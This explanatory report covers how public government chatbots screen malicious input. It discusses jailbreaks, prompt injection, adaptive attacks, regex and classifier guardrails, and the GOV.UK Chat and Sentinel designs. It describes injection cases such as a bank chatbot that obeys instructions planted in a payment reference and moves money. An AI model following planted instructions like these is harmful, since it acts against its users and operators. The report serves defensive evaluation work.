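# Screening malicious requests to public chatbots: fixed and adaptive attacks, and what red-teaming can show

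## What a public chatbot has to screen, and against whom

A public chatbot is a program that answers typed questions from anyone who opens it. Companies use them for customer service, and governments use them to explain taxes, benefits and permits. Current chatbots rely on a large language model (LLM), software trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage with plausible next words. Most users want an answer, but a few want to make the chatbot write something offensive or dangerous, use it for unrelated work, or obtain information the operator meant to keep private.

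Developers train models to refuse many harmful requests, but this training sometimes fails, so operators add guardrails, which are separate checks on what goes into or comes out of the model. Some guardrails are fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden phrases, which always produce the same result for the same text. Others are classifiers, models that score a text or a conversation for harm. To test the training and the guardrails, operators commission red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses.

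### The path of a question

When someone asks a town council's chatbot how to renew a parking permit, the council's software may check the question before doing anything else. It then searches the council's documents for passages about permits and assembles a single text for the model. That text contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, normally hidden from users), any earlier turns of the conversation, the retrieved passages and the question. The software may also check the model's reply before showing it to the user, and it logs the exchange so that staff can review it later.

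Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model answers from documents that the software fetches for the question, rather than from what it retained from training. The search usually matches passages to the question by meaning. Software converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their content, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, works this way, with one guardrail before the model writes and another after, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) by the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds the chatbot. RAG ties answers to approved text. It also limits what a user could extract, since the model can repeat any text the software gives it.

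An LLM receives instructions and data in a single stream of text, and nothing in the model's workings keeps them apart. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security problems of LLM applications to this shared channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote in December 2025 for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security body, compares the problem with an older attack. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by fixing in advance which part of a query is command and which part is data. An LLM can't be given the same separation, because it only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. David C thinks the problem may never be fully fixed, and advises designers to limit the damage a successful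 attack can do.

### What attackers want

*Thinking about the security of AI systems*, an August 2023 NCSC post by Martin R, was an early official source to list what can go wrong, including offensive content, disclosure of confidential information, and unintended effects in other systems that act on the model's output without checking it. The last is a small risk for a chatbot that only answers questions. For such a service, the attackers' aims that matter are obtaining prohibited output, using the model for free, and extracting data.

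Harmful output and embarrassing output are only loosely related. Instructions for a crime can hurt people who never used the chatbot, whereas a rude poem about a minister hurts mainly the operator, and only if the person who extracted it publishes it. GDS's public post *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) acknowledges that no LLM is immune to such manipulation, but says a typical user is highly unlikely to see the results, which appear only when someone sets out to force them.

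Other people want to use a public chatbot to write their essays or software at the operator's expense. Operators generally pay by the amount of text the model processes, so even harmless output costs them money. *AI Insights*, a British government guidance series, describes an extreme form called denial of wallet, in which an attacker uses so much of the model's capacity that the service is no longer viable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that the wider category, "unbounded consumption", rose from tenth to sixth in the 2026 ranking of LLM risks by OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation. OWASP recommends limiting the number of requests from any one source.

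Data exfiltration means getting information out of a system to someone not entitled to it. The information may be the system prompt, documents in the store, details from another person's conversation, or text the model memorised in training. The stakes depend on what the chatbot can reach, and are much higher for a store of customer files than for one of published web pages.

The three aims call for different checks. Training a classifier on dangerous requests does not teach it to flag requests for homework help. It may also miss a polite request for the system prompt, because nothing in that request is harmful. A good score against one aim is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier will do against the others.

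### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a request worded to make a language model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. Prompt injection means putting instructions into text the model reads so that it follows them instead of its operator or user. The injection is direct when the user types the instructions and indirect when they arrive in a document or web page.

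David C gives a mild example of an indirect attack. A recruiter asks an LLM to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. An earlier NCSC warning, summarised in TechFinitive's *AI chatbots a security risk due to LLMs*, described a more serious hypothetical case. An attacker sends a bank customer a payment with instructions in the reference field. When the customer later asks the bank's chatbot about the month's spending, the chatbot reads the reference and transfers money to the attacker. The customer's question is harmless, so a check on questions alone would find nothing. The bank would also have to screen the material its software fetches, or stop the chatbot from moving money.

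People use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" in different ways. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, complained in March 2024 (Willison (2024)) that people keep using it to mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct attack by the user, and accepts that an injection may include one. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* record of October 2025 defines jailbreaking more broadly than either, as a user eliciting any output outside the chatbot's intended use. Getting a tax chatbot to write a harmless poem would meet that definition, though no model developer forbids such poems. Two organisations that report how many jailbreaks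 they found may therefore have counted different things.

There is little evidence on how often prompt injection happens in practice. OWASP (2026) bases its top-ten list on both expert judgement and incident records, and practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine noted that it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners were overrating the threat.

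### Static and adaptive attacks

A shopkeeper with a list of the serial numbers of known forged banknotes can refuse every note on it, so the list performs perfectly when someone tests the shop with last year's forgeries. But a forger who watches which notes the shopkeeper refuses can go home and print a batch with different serial numbers. The shopkeeper will accept the new notes while still refusing every note on the list.

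Last year's forgeries correspond to a static attack, which its author fixes before the test and does not change in response to the defence. The forger at the counter carries out an adaptive attack, revising each attempt in light of the defence's design or its replies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. Its static attacks are fixed templates that take no account of the defence in use, while its adaptive attackers observe the outcome of each attempt and revise. An adaptive attacker needs no inside knowledge, because they can learn from refusals. Revising does leave traces, however, and David C, who expects attackers to need several tries to hone an attack, recommends logging enough to notice the early failures.

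Papers apply these adjectives to different things, which is confusing. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "static" to describe a test made up of a fixed list of known injections. Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) use "adaptable" to describe a defence in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*. Their detector, BAGEL, combines the verdicts of several small classifiers, and its operator can add another when a new type of attack appears. They tested it on prompts from sources not used in its training. Those prompts were new to the detector, but nobody had revised them to get past it, so the attacks were static in the sense used here. An adaptable defence can therefore do very well against static attacks without ever having been tested against adaptive ones. In what follows, "static" and "adaptive" always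 describe the attack, "dynamic" means the same as "adaptive", and a list of attacks drawn up in advance is a fixed test set.

### The two errors of a filter

A filter can fail by letting a malicious request through (a missed attack) or by flagging a harmless one (a false alarm). Its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags.

A classifier typically gives each text a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the service blocks the text or passes it to a person. A lower threshold catches more attacks and stops more innocent questions; a higher one does the reverse. No setting removes both errors unless the scores of malicious and harmless texts do not overlap, and in practice they do. Hassan and colleagues set each threshold to maximise a measure called the F1 score:

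F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious prompts that the classifier flags. On the unfamiliar prompts, the basic version of BAGEL missed 34.2% of the malicious ones and flagged 30.7% of the harmless ones.

The effect of those rates on a live service depends on how rare attacks are. If 100 of 10,000 questions were malicious, a filter with BAGEL's rates would stop about 66 attacks and about 3,040 harmless questions. Everyday questions about permits are probably easier to recognize as harmless than the prompts in a research collection, so there might be far fewer false alarms. But even a false positive rate of 1% would give 99 false alarms, more than the number of attacks caught. Precision, and therefore the F1 score, depends on the proportion of attacks in the sample, so the best threshold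 for a collection full of attacks may work badly for a public service.

### Attack success rate

The figure that researchers quote most often is the attack success rate: the share of attempts, or of target questions, on which an attack works. The two versions can differ enormously. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined an earlier study that credited one jailbreaking method with a rate of 89% and a rival with 31%. The first method had drawn 392 responses to each harmful question and put forward the most promising; the second had drawn one. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

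1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1% and *k* at 392, that comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also put unaltered questions, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. They asked each question 50 times, at a setting that makes replies vary widely, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the questions. This figure somewhat overstates the danger because, by their own account, many of the questions in that collection were not really harmful.

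Researchers often use another model to decide whether an attack succeeded, and that model's mistakes affect the reported success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems. A judge that is right on 80% of the replies from each system can report a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other, if it misses more successes than it wrongly counts for the first and does the reverse for the second. The success rate also depends on the stage at which success is measured. Hassan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the detector passes a malicious prompt as benign, even if the model behind it would have refused to answer.

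### Why a public service is a special case

The operator of a public chatbot may know nothing about its users, whereas a company that gives a chatbot to its own staff knows who they are and can discipline them. Some public chatbots are less anonymous than others. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, users of that chatbot sign in through an app, and a code groups their conversations together. An operator with such a code can link repeated failed attempts to one account and close that account, which the operator of an open web page cannot easily do.

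The attacker's main advantage is being able to keep trying. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 50, and a patient person or a simple program can make many more attempts than that unless the operator sets a limit. A limit helps, but someone with several accounts can get around it.

False alarms also do more harm than they would in many private settings. A person who asks a government chatbot about an overdose, an abusive partner or an immigration offence may use the same words as someone with bad intentions, and may have no other convenient source of help. GDS describes balancing safety with natural conversation as a central design challenge, and tries to offer users a constructive way forward when the chatbot cannot do what they ask. More precise explanations of refusals help honest users rephrase their questions, but adaptive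 attackers learn from them too.

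## Fixed rules and lists of known attacks

The simplest guardrail is a list of forbidden words and phrases. The operator's software rejects any question that contains one of them before it reaches the model. Single words make poor entries, because "kill" appears in questions about weeds as well as in threats. Longer phrases, such as those telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, cause fewer false alarms.

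A regular expression, or regex, describes the form of a text rather than its exact wording. The pattern `\d{16}` matches any 16 digits in a row, and a slightly longer pattern matches anything that looks like an email address. A pattern can also match many variants of a phrase, such as any of several verbs followed by any of several nouns.

### GOV.UK Chat's check for personal data

GOV.UK Chat, which GDS began opening to all users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026, has a check of this kind. In its October 2025 record, GDS describes regular expressions that search each incoming question for common types of personal data, including email addresses, phone numbers and payment card numbers. Text with an @ in the middle and no spaces counts as an email address, and a string of 16 digits with no letters among them counts as a card number. If any pattern matches, the software rejects the question and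 tells the user.

The check runs before the software saves the question, so it keeps personal data out of the records that GDS holds for 12 months. It protects users who share too much, but does little to stop someone trying to manipulate the model. It also reduces what a thief could steal, because the service doesn't store data such as card numbers.

The patterns only work on data with a recognisable format. A user might give her full name, say she lives in the old bakery opposite the church in a named village, and ask what benefits she can claim now that her husband has left. Her question would pass because it contains no @ or long number, although it reveals far more about her than a phone number would. GDS warns users that its system will process any personal data the filters miss. It expects a later check on the answer to catch most personal data that the model repeats. *GOV.UK Chat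 Guardrails* describes this check as another call to the language model. *Overview of Guardrails*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, suggests regular expressions for basic personal data and separate tools for names and addresses.

Operators can add formats as they think of them. *Stripping Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* documents a different GOV.UK tool, which removes data such as visa application numbers and password reset codes. But somebody has to write each new pattern, and no pattern will cover a description like "the old bakery opposite the church".

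The card pattern also rejects harmless questions. If a user copies a 16-digit reference number from a letter and asks what to do next, the software will treat it as a card number. Order numbers can cause the same problem. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, lists a format for them of 8 or 16 characters, which may all be digits. The software will also reject a user who asks whether an email is a scam and includes the sender's address.

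A checksum would remove most of the false alarms from reference numbers. Card issuers choose the final digit of each card number so that the whole number passes the Luhn test. The test doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. A number passes if the total is a multiple of 10, which is true of only about one random number in ten. In March 2026, ajv009, a developer on the Drupal website-software project, tried the test on harmless numbers that matched a card pattern, including barcodes, book numbers and timestamps (*checksum-validated PII guardrail plugins*). False alarms fell from 21 to 7. A third of the numbers still passed, rather than a tenth, but there were very few of them and the developer had picked them by hand. GDS mentions no checksum, and writes that it can "safely conclude" that 16 digits are a card number.

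### Matching known attacks

An attacker can endlessly reword a request, but not a card number. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) measured how much this matters by running the regular expressions from prompt-shield, an open-source detector, on several collections of prompts with the detector's trained components turned off.

| Collection | Contents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| deepset | 60 attacks, mostly reworded | 1 (1.7%) |
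| LLMail-Inject | 1,000 attacks, mostly direct commands to override instructions | 978 (97.8%) |
| Three outside benchmarks | 8,276 attacks of mixed types | 5,218 (63.0%) |
| NotInject | 339 harmless prompts with attack-like vocabulary | 3 (0.9%) |

The same patterns caught nearly everything in one collection and almost nothing in another, so a detection rate for a set of rules means little without a description of the attacks it was tested on. In the three outside benchmarks, which Munirathinam had not used to design the patterns, they caught about 92% of explicit attempts to override instructions but only about 37% of subtle indirect injections, in which the planted instruction reads like an ordinary task.

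The patterns also caught about 99% of attacks aimed at stealing data, but these attacks contained giveaways such as account identifiers and the web addresses where the data should be sent. A user who asks for the system prompt gives no such clue. In another test, on 30 attacks hidden in invented business documents, Munirathinam added two other detectors to the patterns. The combination caught every attempt to steal data but only one in six attempts to extract the system prompt.

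To catch reworded attacks, some detectors compare the meaning of a question with a store of known attacks. They use the same technique as the document search in a RAG system. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

similarity score = highest value of cos(question, attack) across all stored attacks

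*Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models* (Onitiju and Vakilinia, 2026) uses this score to recognise requests that the model play a character with no rules. Renaming the character would defeat a blocklist of names but changes the score little. An attack unlike anything in the store will still get through.

Munirathinam tried a different comparison method, borrowed from software for comparing DNA sequences. It lines up the words of a question with about 80 stored attack templates, adds 3 points for each identical word and 2 for a listed synonym, and subtracts 1 for each mismatch or gap. On the deepset collection, this raised the number of attacks caught from 1 to 14 out of 60. On NotInject, it raised false alarms from 3 to 13 out of 339, because a request to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration shares some words with a request to see the model's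 instructions. The method caught none of 20 attacks that Munirathinam had reworded while looking at the synonym list.

### Adding up suspicious features

Software can give points for each suspicious feature of a question and reject the question if the total is too high, instead of rejecting it on a single match. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) assigns a weight of 3.6 to any explicit attempt to override instructions, and subtracts 1.0 from the score of a prompt that only discusses subjects such as jailbreak detection. The deduction does not apply if the prompt also contains evidence of an override, so a student who quotes an attack to ask about it may not receive the deduction.

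Onitiju and Vakilinia built a larger system of this type. It scores a prompt on eight features, among them similarity to known characters, hypothetical language, signs of urgency and signs of disguised text. For each category of attack, it then calculates

category score = sum of (weight × feature score)

and compares the result with a threshold for that category. The role-playing category, for example, takes 0.7 times the similarity score plus 0.3 times a count of explicitly unethical phrases, and has a threshold of 0.65. The complete framework also includes a trained classifier for toxic language. Onitiju and Vakilinia report that it detected 83% of attacks, averaged over six categories, and flagged 5% of harmless prompts. Detection ranged from 94% for role-playing to 68% for social engineering, which relies on flattery, urgency or claims of authority. The checks took 15.4 milliseconds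 on an ordinary laptop.

There are reasons to discount these figures because of how the test data were made. Onitiju and Vakilinia collected jailbreaks from online forums and code repositories in 2025, then expanded the set to 10,000 by generating variants that kept each attack's basic method. They tuned the weights on 2,000 of these prompts and describe no separate final test on attacks from other sources, so the detector may have been tested on prompts very similar to those used to tune it. The attacks were also static, meaning they did not adapt to the detector.

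There were only 400 harmless prompts, and they involved tasks such as technical documentation, creative writing and role-playing games, not questions to a public service. The 9% false positive rate for hypothetical discussions does not correspond to a whole number of the 40 prompts in that category.

The test for disguised text can flag ordinary questions. It looks for three signs: a long unbroken run of letters and digits that could be encoded text, unusual accent marks, and any word of three or more capital letters. The score is the share of these signs present, and the threshold is 0.30. A question that mentions HMRC, the British tax authority, would score 0.33 and count as an attack. By the published formula, one phrase from the urgency list is also enough to cross the threshold for social engineering, so a person asking for urgent help with an eviction could be flagged. The rule about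 capitals is hard to reconcile with the reported false positive rate of 3% on technical documentation, which is usually full of abbreviations. The system that produced the results may not match the published formulas.

Onitiju and Vakilinia also report detecting 79% of data exfiltration attempts, but their tables give no weights or threshold for that category. An operator could not reproduce the result or work out which attempts the system would miss.

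### Rules with a small classifier

*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) compares 75 hand-written patterns with a small trained classifier. Both belong to Parapet, which passes each request through several layers. Nearly everything the patterns flagged was an attack (99.2% precision), but they caught only 14.1% of attacks. The classifier caught 96.0%, with a precision of 88.5%.

This classifier is much simpler than a language model. It breaks the text into overlapping fragments of three to five characters, adds up the fragments' weights, and flags the text if the total is above zero. Unlike in a hand-made scoring system, the weights come from 5,000 training examples. Corll matched attacks with harmless texts of similar language, topic, length and format, so that the classifier could not succeed by learning, say, that attacks tend to be in English.

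The test set had 524 cases, 248 malicious and 276 harmless, from public collections in four languages. Corll set these cases aside before training and checked for duplicates, having found that an earlier comparison model had trained on 18.6% of its own test set. These precautions make the classifier's result more credible, though the attacks were static. The figures for the patterns are less certain. Catching 14.1% of the 248 attacks means catching 35. A single false alarm would then reduce precision to 97.2%, so the 99.2% figure must come from a different set or contain an error. Either way, the patterns missed most attacks and raised few false alarms.

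The classifier flagged 31 of the 276 harmless texts, or 11%. It did much worse on 2,386 harmless security documents that quote or discuss attacks, flagging 51.9% of them. Raising the threshold cut this to 12.3%. An operator could hardly refuse every question such a classifier flags, but could use it to choose which questions to send for a slower check.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* combines the two methods differently. RoBERTa, a small language model, estimates how likely a prompt is to be malicious, and a simple statistical formula combines that estimate with the scores from the rules. A strong signal from either the rules or the model can still count when the other detects nothing unusual.

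### Limits on length and rate

Some rules ignore a message's wording. Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* advises developers to accept only an approved set of characters, which excludes invisible ones, and to limit the length of a message. A length limit hampers jailbreaks that need a long imaginary scenario, but it also stops users from pasting in long official letters, so the right limit depends on what the service is for.

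Limits on the number of questions protect the operator's budget and slow repeated attempts. *Handling OpenAI Rate Limits within the GOV.UK Chat Application* (2024) describes an early decision about that chatbot, made when it depended on OpenAI's models. The team expected that a flood of questions would quickly use up its prepaid allowance and force staff to switch the chatbot off by hand. It accepted this risk for a trial with a fixed number of users and planned an automatic response for the full launch.

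An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 40% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts. A limit of ten questions a day spreads those attempts over five days, which leaves time for someone to notice. OWASP's *Input threats* treats unusually frequent use as a sign of a possible attack. Munirathinam's detector keeps a record of near misses from each source. In one test, ten prompts from the same source scored 0.65, just under the threshold of 0.70, and passed. The software then lowered the threshold for that source and blocked an eleventh prompt that scored 0.63, while a prompt with the same score from another source passed. This makes probing harder, unless the attacker can easily switch accounts.

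### When to use a rule

Fixed rules are fast and take almost no compute. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) timed their rules at 0.1 milliseconds and a small fine-tuned language model at about 800 milliseconds, although they were screening the actions of AI agents rather than questions to a chatbot. Rules also have no instructions for an attacker to override, whereas a guardrail built on a language model is itself open to prompt injection because it has to read the attacker's text.

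Corll's classifier also has both advantages, since it runs in under a millisecond and only adds up weights. But rules are easier to audit. Staff can read a pattern, predict what it will match and correct it the same day, while the classifier's thousands of weights on fragments of words are much harder to interpret. Rules also let the service tell an honest user exactly what to remove from a rejected question.

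The same predictability helps an attacker. Wording that gets past a fixed rule once will keep getting past it until somebody changes the rule, and a few rejections can reveal what the rule matches. Anyone can read the patterns in an open-source detector without making an attempt. Operators must therefore keep adding patterns, including for other languages, and each addition may catch more harmless questions.

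Rules work best on things whose form an author cannot freely change, such as card numbers with a checksum, message length and the number of requests per account. The same is true of exact copies of text the operator already holds, which is why GovTech suggests checking a chatbot's replies for words that overlap with its system prompt. A list of known jailbreaks and prompt injections can easily stop people who paste in an attack they found online, but it offers little protection against anyone prepared to rephrase the attack.

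## How the British and Singaporean governments screen chatbot questions

Because fixed rules miss reworded attacks, the British and Singaporean governments also use guardrails that respond to meaning. GDS built its guardrails for a single chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, and uses a large language model to judge each question and each answer. GovTech runs Sentinel, a shared service for Singapore government applications. Sentinel gives a text several separate scores, and the maximum allowed score is set separately for each application.

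### GOV.UK Chat's layers

If a question passes the check for personal data, the software uses a language model to check whether the question is a jailbreak attempt. The model returns either pass or fail, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. This result has no threshold to adjust, so if the jailbreak check is slightly too strict, GDS has to rewrite the model's instructions and test them again.

A router then sorts questions by what the user wants. GDS gives the model a fixed set of response strategies, and the model picks one. "Hi, how are you?" counts as a greeting, while a question about childcare goes on to the document search. The router can also protect the service by turning away irrelevant requests that involve no trickery, such as a polite request for help with a history essay. GDS measures the router's precision and recall on questions whose correct category it already knows, but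 it keeps those questions private and doesn't publish the scores.

The search covers about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, which GDS has split into roughly 700,000 passages. The system prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages the search finds and to ignore its training data. The model's training can still affect its answers, so this instruction makes unsuitable answers less likely but does not rule them out.

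For that reason, a second model call checks the finished answer against a numbered list of rules on subjects such as personal information, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal. If the answer breaks none of them, the checking model returns "False" and the user sees the answer. If it breaks rules 3 and 4, for example, the model returns "True" with those numbers, and the software converts them into names that staff can understand. Staff can also paste the check's instructions into a testing site run by Anthropic, which develops the model, and ask the model why it reached a verdict. Its explanation may help them find a badly worded rule, though models do not always explain their own verdicts accurately.

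GDS's October 2025 record lists one language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for routing, answering and checking. An attack that fools the model in one role might therefore fool it in another. The output check still helps because it judges the answer as well as the question. A disguised request may pass the first check but produce an answer that is plainly about something illegal, which the output check could then catch.

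### Why GDS chose one combined output check

The output check dates from the summer of 2024. Red-teaming had produced bad answers that the team did not believe it could prevent by rewording the model's instructions. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024), a decision record from July, compares three ways of checking answers before users see them.

One option was to make a separate model call for each rule. Staff could then see which rule an answer had broken, change one rule without affecting the others, and use a cheaper model for the easy ones. But every call has to include the answer, so checking eight rules would mean paying for the same text eight times. The team would also use up its allowance from OpenAI, its supplier at the time, much faster, and GDS expected users to wait longer.

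Putting all the rules into one call is cheaper and faster, but GDS worried that the verdict would be harder to interpret and that a long, complicated prompt might make the model fail. The numbered verdicts partly address the first problem, since staff can see which rules the model flagged as broken. They don't address the second, and a model given a dozen rules at once may miss one that it would have applied correctly alone.

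GDS also considered fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task. It expected a fine-tuned model to be accurate and well suited to the service, but the model would need a large set of examples, and more training whenever the rules changed. The team did some preliminary work with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and then stopped.

GDS chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, partly because the approach had tested well and partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot. It acknowledged that, without a finished fine-tuned model, it would have no evidence for comparing the two. It also put off the question of whether the order of the rules affected the verdicts. The decision was sensible for a team with little time, but it does not show that a combined check is more accurate than the alternatives.

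In the same record, GDS says it planned to pay particular attention to false positives, because they would stop people using the service for legitimate questions. Missed answers would also harm users, but GDS considered them acceptable in a closed pilot. That argument is much weaker now that anyone with the app can use the chatbot.

### Publishing the code but not the prompts

The British government's service standard, a set of requirements for public digital services, includes publishing new source code. The GOV.UK Chat team did not comply at first, partly because the government had not yet announced the chatbot. According to GDS's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the team decided in January 2025 to compromise by publishing the program's logic and keeping the prompts and some of the configuration in a private repository.

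GDS's main reason was security. Its own jailbreak tests had shown that seeing the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. This is credible because GOV.UK Chat uses a commercial model that anyone can pay to use, so an attacker with the exact prompts could build a copy of the guardrails and practise on it. The failed attempts would not appear in the real service's logs, so GDS would lose an early warning.

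GDS's other reason for not publishing the prompts was reputational, since they contain inflammatory language as examples of what the chatbot should not say. This is a weaker argument for keeping everything private, because the team could remove the offensive examples and publish the rest.

Secrecy also has disadvantages for the public. A government chatbot that refuses to discuss "political rhetoric" needs a definition of it, and people outside GDS cannot check whether that definition is fair or whether it blocks reasonable criticism of a policy. Outside researchers also cannot look for mistakes in the prompts. GDS could partly address these problems by publishing a full list of the rules in plain English while withholding the exact wording. An attacker could learn from the list what the guardrails look for, but would find it much less useful than the exact wording for rehearsing an attack.

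Keeping the prompts private also made extra work for the developers. The private material came to about 80 kilobytes, or some 13,000 words if it were all ordinary English. GDS had to rewrite the project's history to remove old copies, discard past discussions of code changes, and set up a process to keep the public and private parts consistent. The protection lasts only until someone leaks the prompts or gets the chatbot to reveal them, so the guardrails still have to work against an attacker who has read the prompts.

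### The pilots and the public launch

In November 2024, shortly before the first public pilot, GDS said it had encountered jailbreaking in internal tests and had strengthened the guardrails in response.

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the results of that pilot and a later one in the GOV.UK app.

| Pilot | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Web version | 10,136 | 23,838 |
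| App version, over four weeks | 641 | 2,670 |

GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts across the two pilots and reported that the guardrails had prevented all of them. If each attempt was a single question, that is about 1.9% of all questions. Lloyd (2026) made the same claim about the app pilot alone in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer on behalf of the government. The count would leave out any jailbreak that nobody noticed, so its value as evidence depends on how GDS recognised attempts. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI systems, and the testers who carried out a separate IT security check also assessed the chatbot. GDS reports that both found it resilient overall but said nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

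The pilots give only indirect evidence about false alarms. GOV.UK Chat now answers 88% of in-scope questions. If GDS counts blocked questions as unanswered, the guardrails wrongly block at most 12% of in-scope questions. The true figure is probably much lower, because questions can also go unanswered for other reasons, such as unclear wording. Unclear wording was a problem in the web pilot, so GDS let the chatbot ask users what they meant. It made this change before reporting the 88% figure.

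Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. A question that goes through every layer needs four calls to a language model: one for the jailbreak check, one for the router, one to write the answer and one to check it. GDS attributes the delay mainly to the newest models, which are more capable but slower than earlier ones. It tested different speeds on 144 people and found that they were more satisfied with faster answers.

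Streaming can make the wait feel shorter by showing the user the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. Users liked this in tests, but GDS would have to redesign some of its guardrails because the present output check needs a complete answer. An answer about tenancy rights might start with accurate guidance and end with a sentence that breaks a rule, and by then the user would have read most of it. The software could check each sentence before displaying it, but this would require many more calls, and a sentence that looks harmless alone may be unsuitable in context. It could also withdraw an answer halfway through, but this would confuse honest users, and an attacker could still keep what had already appeared.

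GDS made the chatbot available to all users of the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). At the pilots' rate, nearly 290 of those questions would be jailbreak attempts, but GDS's launch figures don't include a new count. GDS reported only that performance matched the recent pilot.

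The potential audience is far larger. The app had 563,000 registered users that month, and Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reported that they have to opt in before using the chatbot. By July, people had downloaded the app more than 600,000 times, though GDS's *GOV.UK app* (2026) put the number of chatbot users only in the "thousands". In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot experimental. GDS plans to explore a public version on the GOV.UK website, where an attacker might not have to sign in.

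### Singapore's shared service

Sentinel is a service that other government software can call. A developer sends it a text and names the detectors to run, and Sentinel returns the results. GovTech lists LionGuard for unsafe content, PromptGuard for jailbreaks and prompt injection, and a detector for off-topic questions. It also planned to add a detector for answers that reveal the system prompt and another, Cloak, for personal data. An agency can use Sentinel with any language model and set its own threshold for each detector.

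GovTech's *Quick Start* (2024) includes an example that shows why separate scores are useful. The sample text is a short, odd request. LionGuard scores it 0 in every category of unsafe content and the off-topic detector scores it only 0.29, but PromptGuard scores it 0.98 for jailbreaking. A service that screened only for offensive language would have let it through. From a single combined score, staff could not tell whether the user had been abusive, gone off topic or tried to manipulate the model, and each of these calls for a different reply.

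The disadvantage is that false alarms accumulate. If three detectors each flag 2% of harmless questions, and never the same ones, the service will reject 6% of them. An agency therefore has to choose each threshold with the others in mind, or use some scores only as a reason to examine a question more closely.

GovTech warns that jailbreak detectors can miss new techniques because developers usually train them on known ones. It promised a benchmarking report on Sentinel, but it gives detailed accuracy figures only for LionGuard and the off-topic detector, not for PromptGuard, the part that deals most directly with attackers.

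In May 2025, GovTech's product page, *Sentinel*, still labelled the tool a proof of concept. But GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* reported that a government platform for building AI applications offers agencies approved commercial models with Sentinel's guardrails already attached.

### LionGuard 2 and local languages

Many Singaporeans write in Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil words, and a classifier trained on American English may not recognise its insults. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier designed for this problem. GovTech has deployed it for government applications.

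LionGuard 2 first sends the text to an OpenAI model that converts it into 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. A small network trained by GovTech then scores those numbers for six kinds of content: hateful, sexual, violent, insulting, related to self-harm, or describing misconduct. It also gives an overall score for whether the text is unsafe. Four of the six categories have two levels of severity. For hateful content, level 1 is a discriminatory remark and level 2 is hate speech, so the network estimates

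p₁ = probability that the text reaches at least level 1

p₂ = probability that it reaches level 2

and its design ensures that p₂ is never greater than p₁. An agency could block anything likely to be hate speech but send a milder remark to a member of staff.

GovTech needed only 26,207 training texts, most of them comments from Singaporean internet forums. Three language models labelled them, and the researchers kept only the texts on which all three agreed. They chose these three from six candidates because their labels most closely matched those of six human annotators. The network takes about a minute to retrain on an ordinary processor, so GovTech can add new slang quickly.

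The researchers used F1, a score that combines precision and recall, to compare LionGuard 2 with other systems. The table gives some of their results as percentages. The Singlish and Tamil texts come from RabakBench, a Singaporean test collection, and the English texts come from a collection published by OpenAI.

| System | Singlish | Tamil | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 70.5 |
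| LionGuard 1 | 58.4 | 69.1 | 55.8 |
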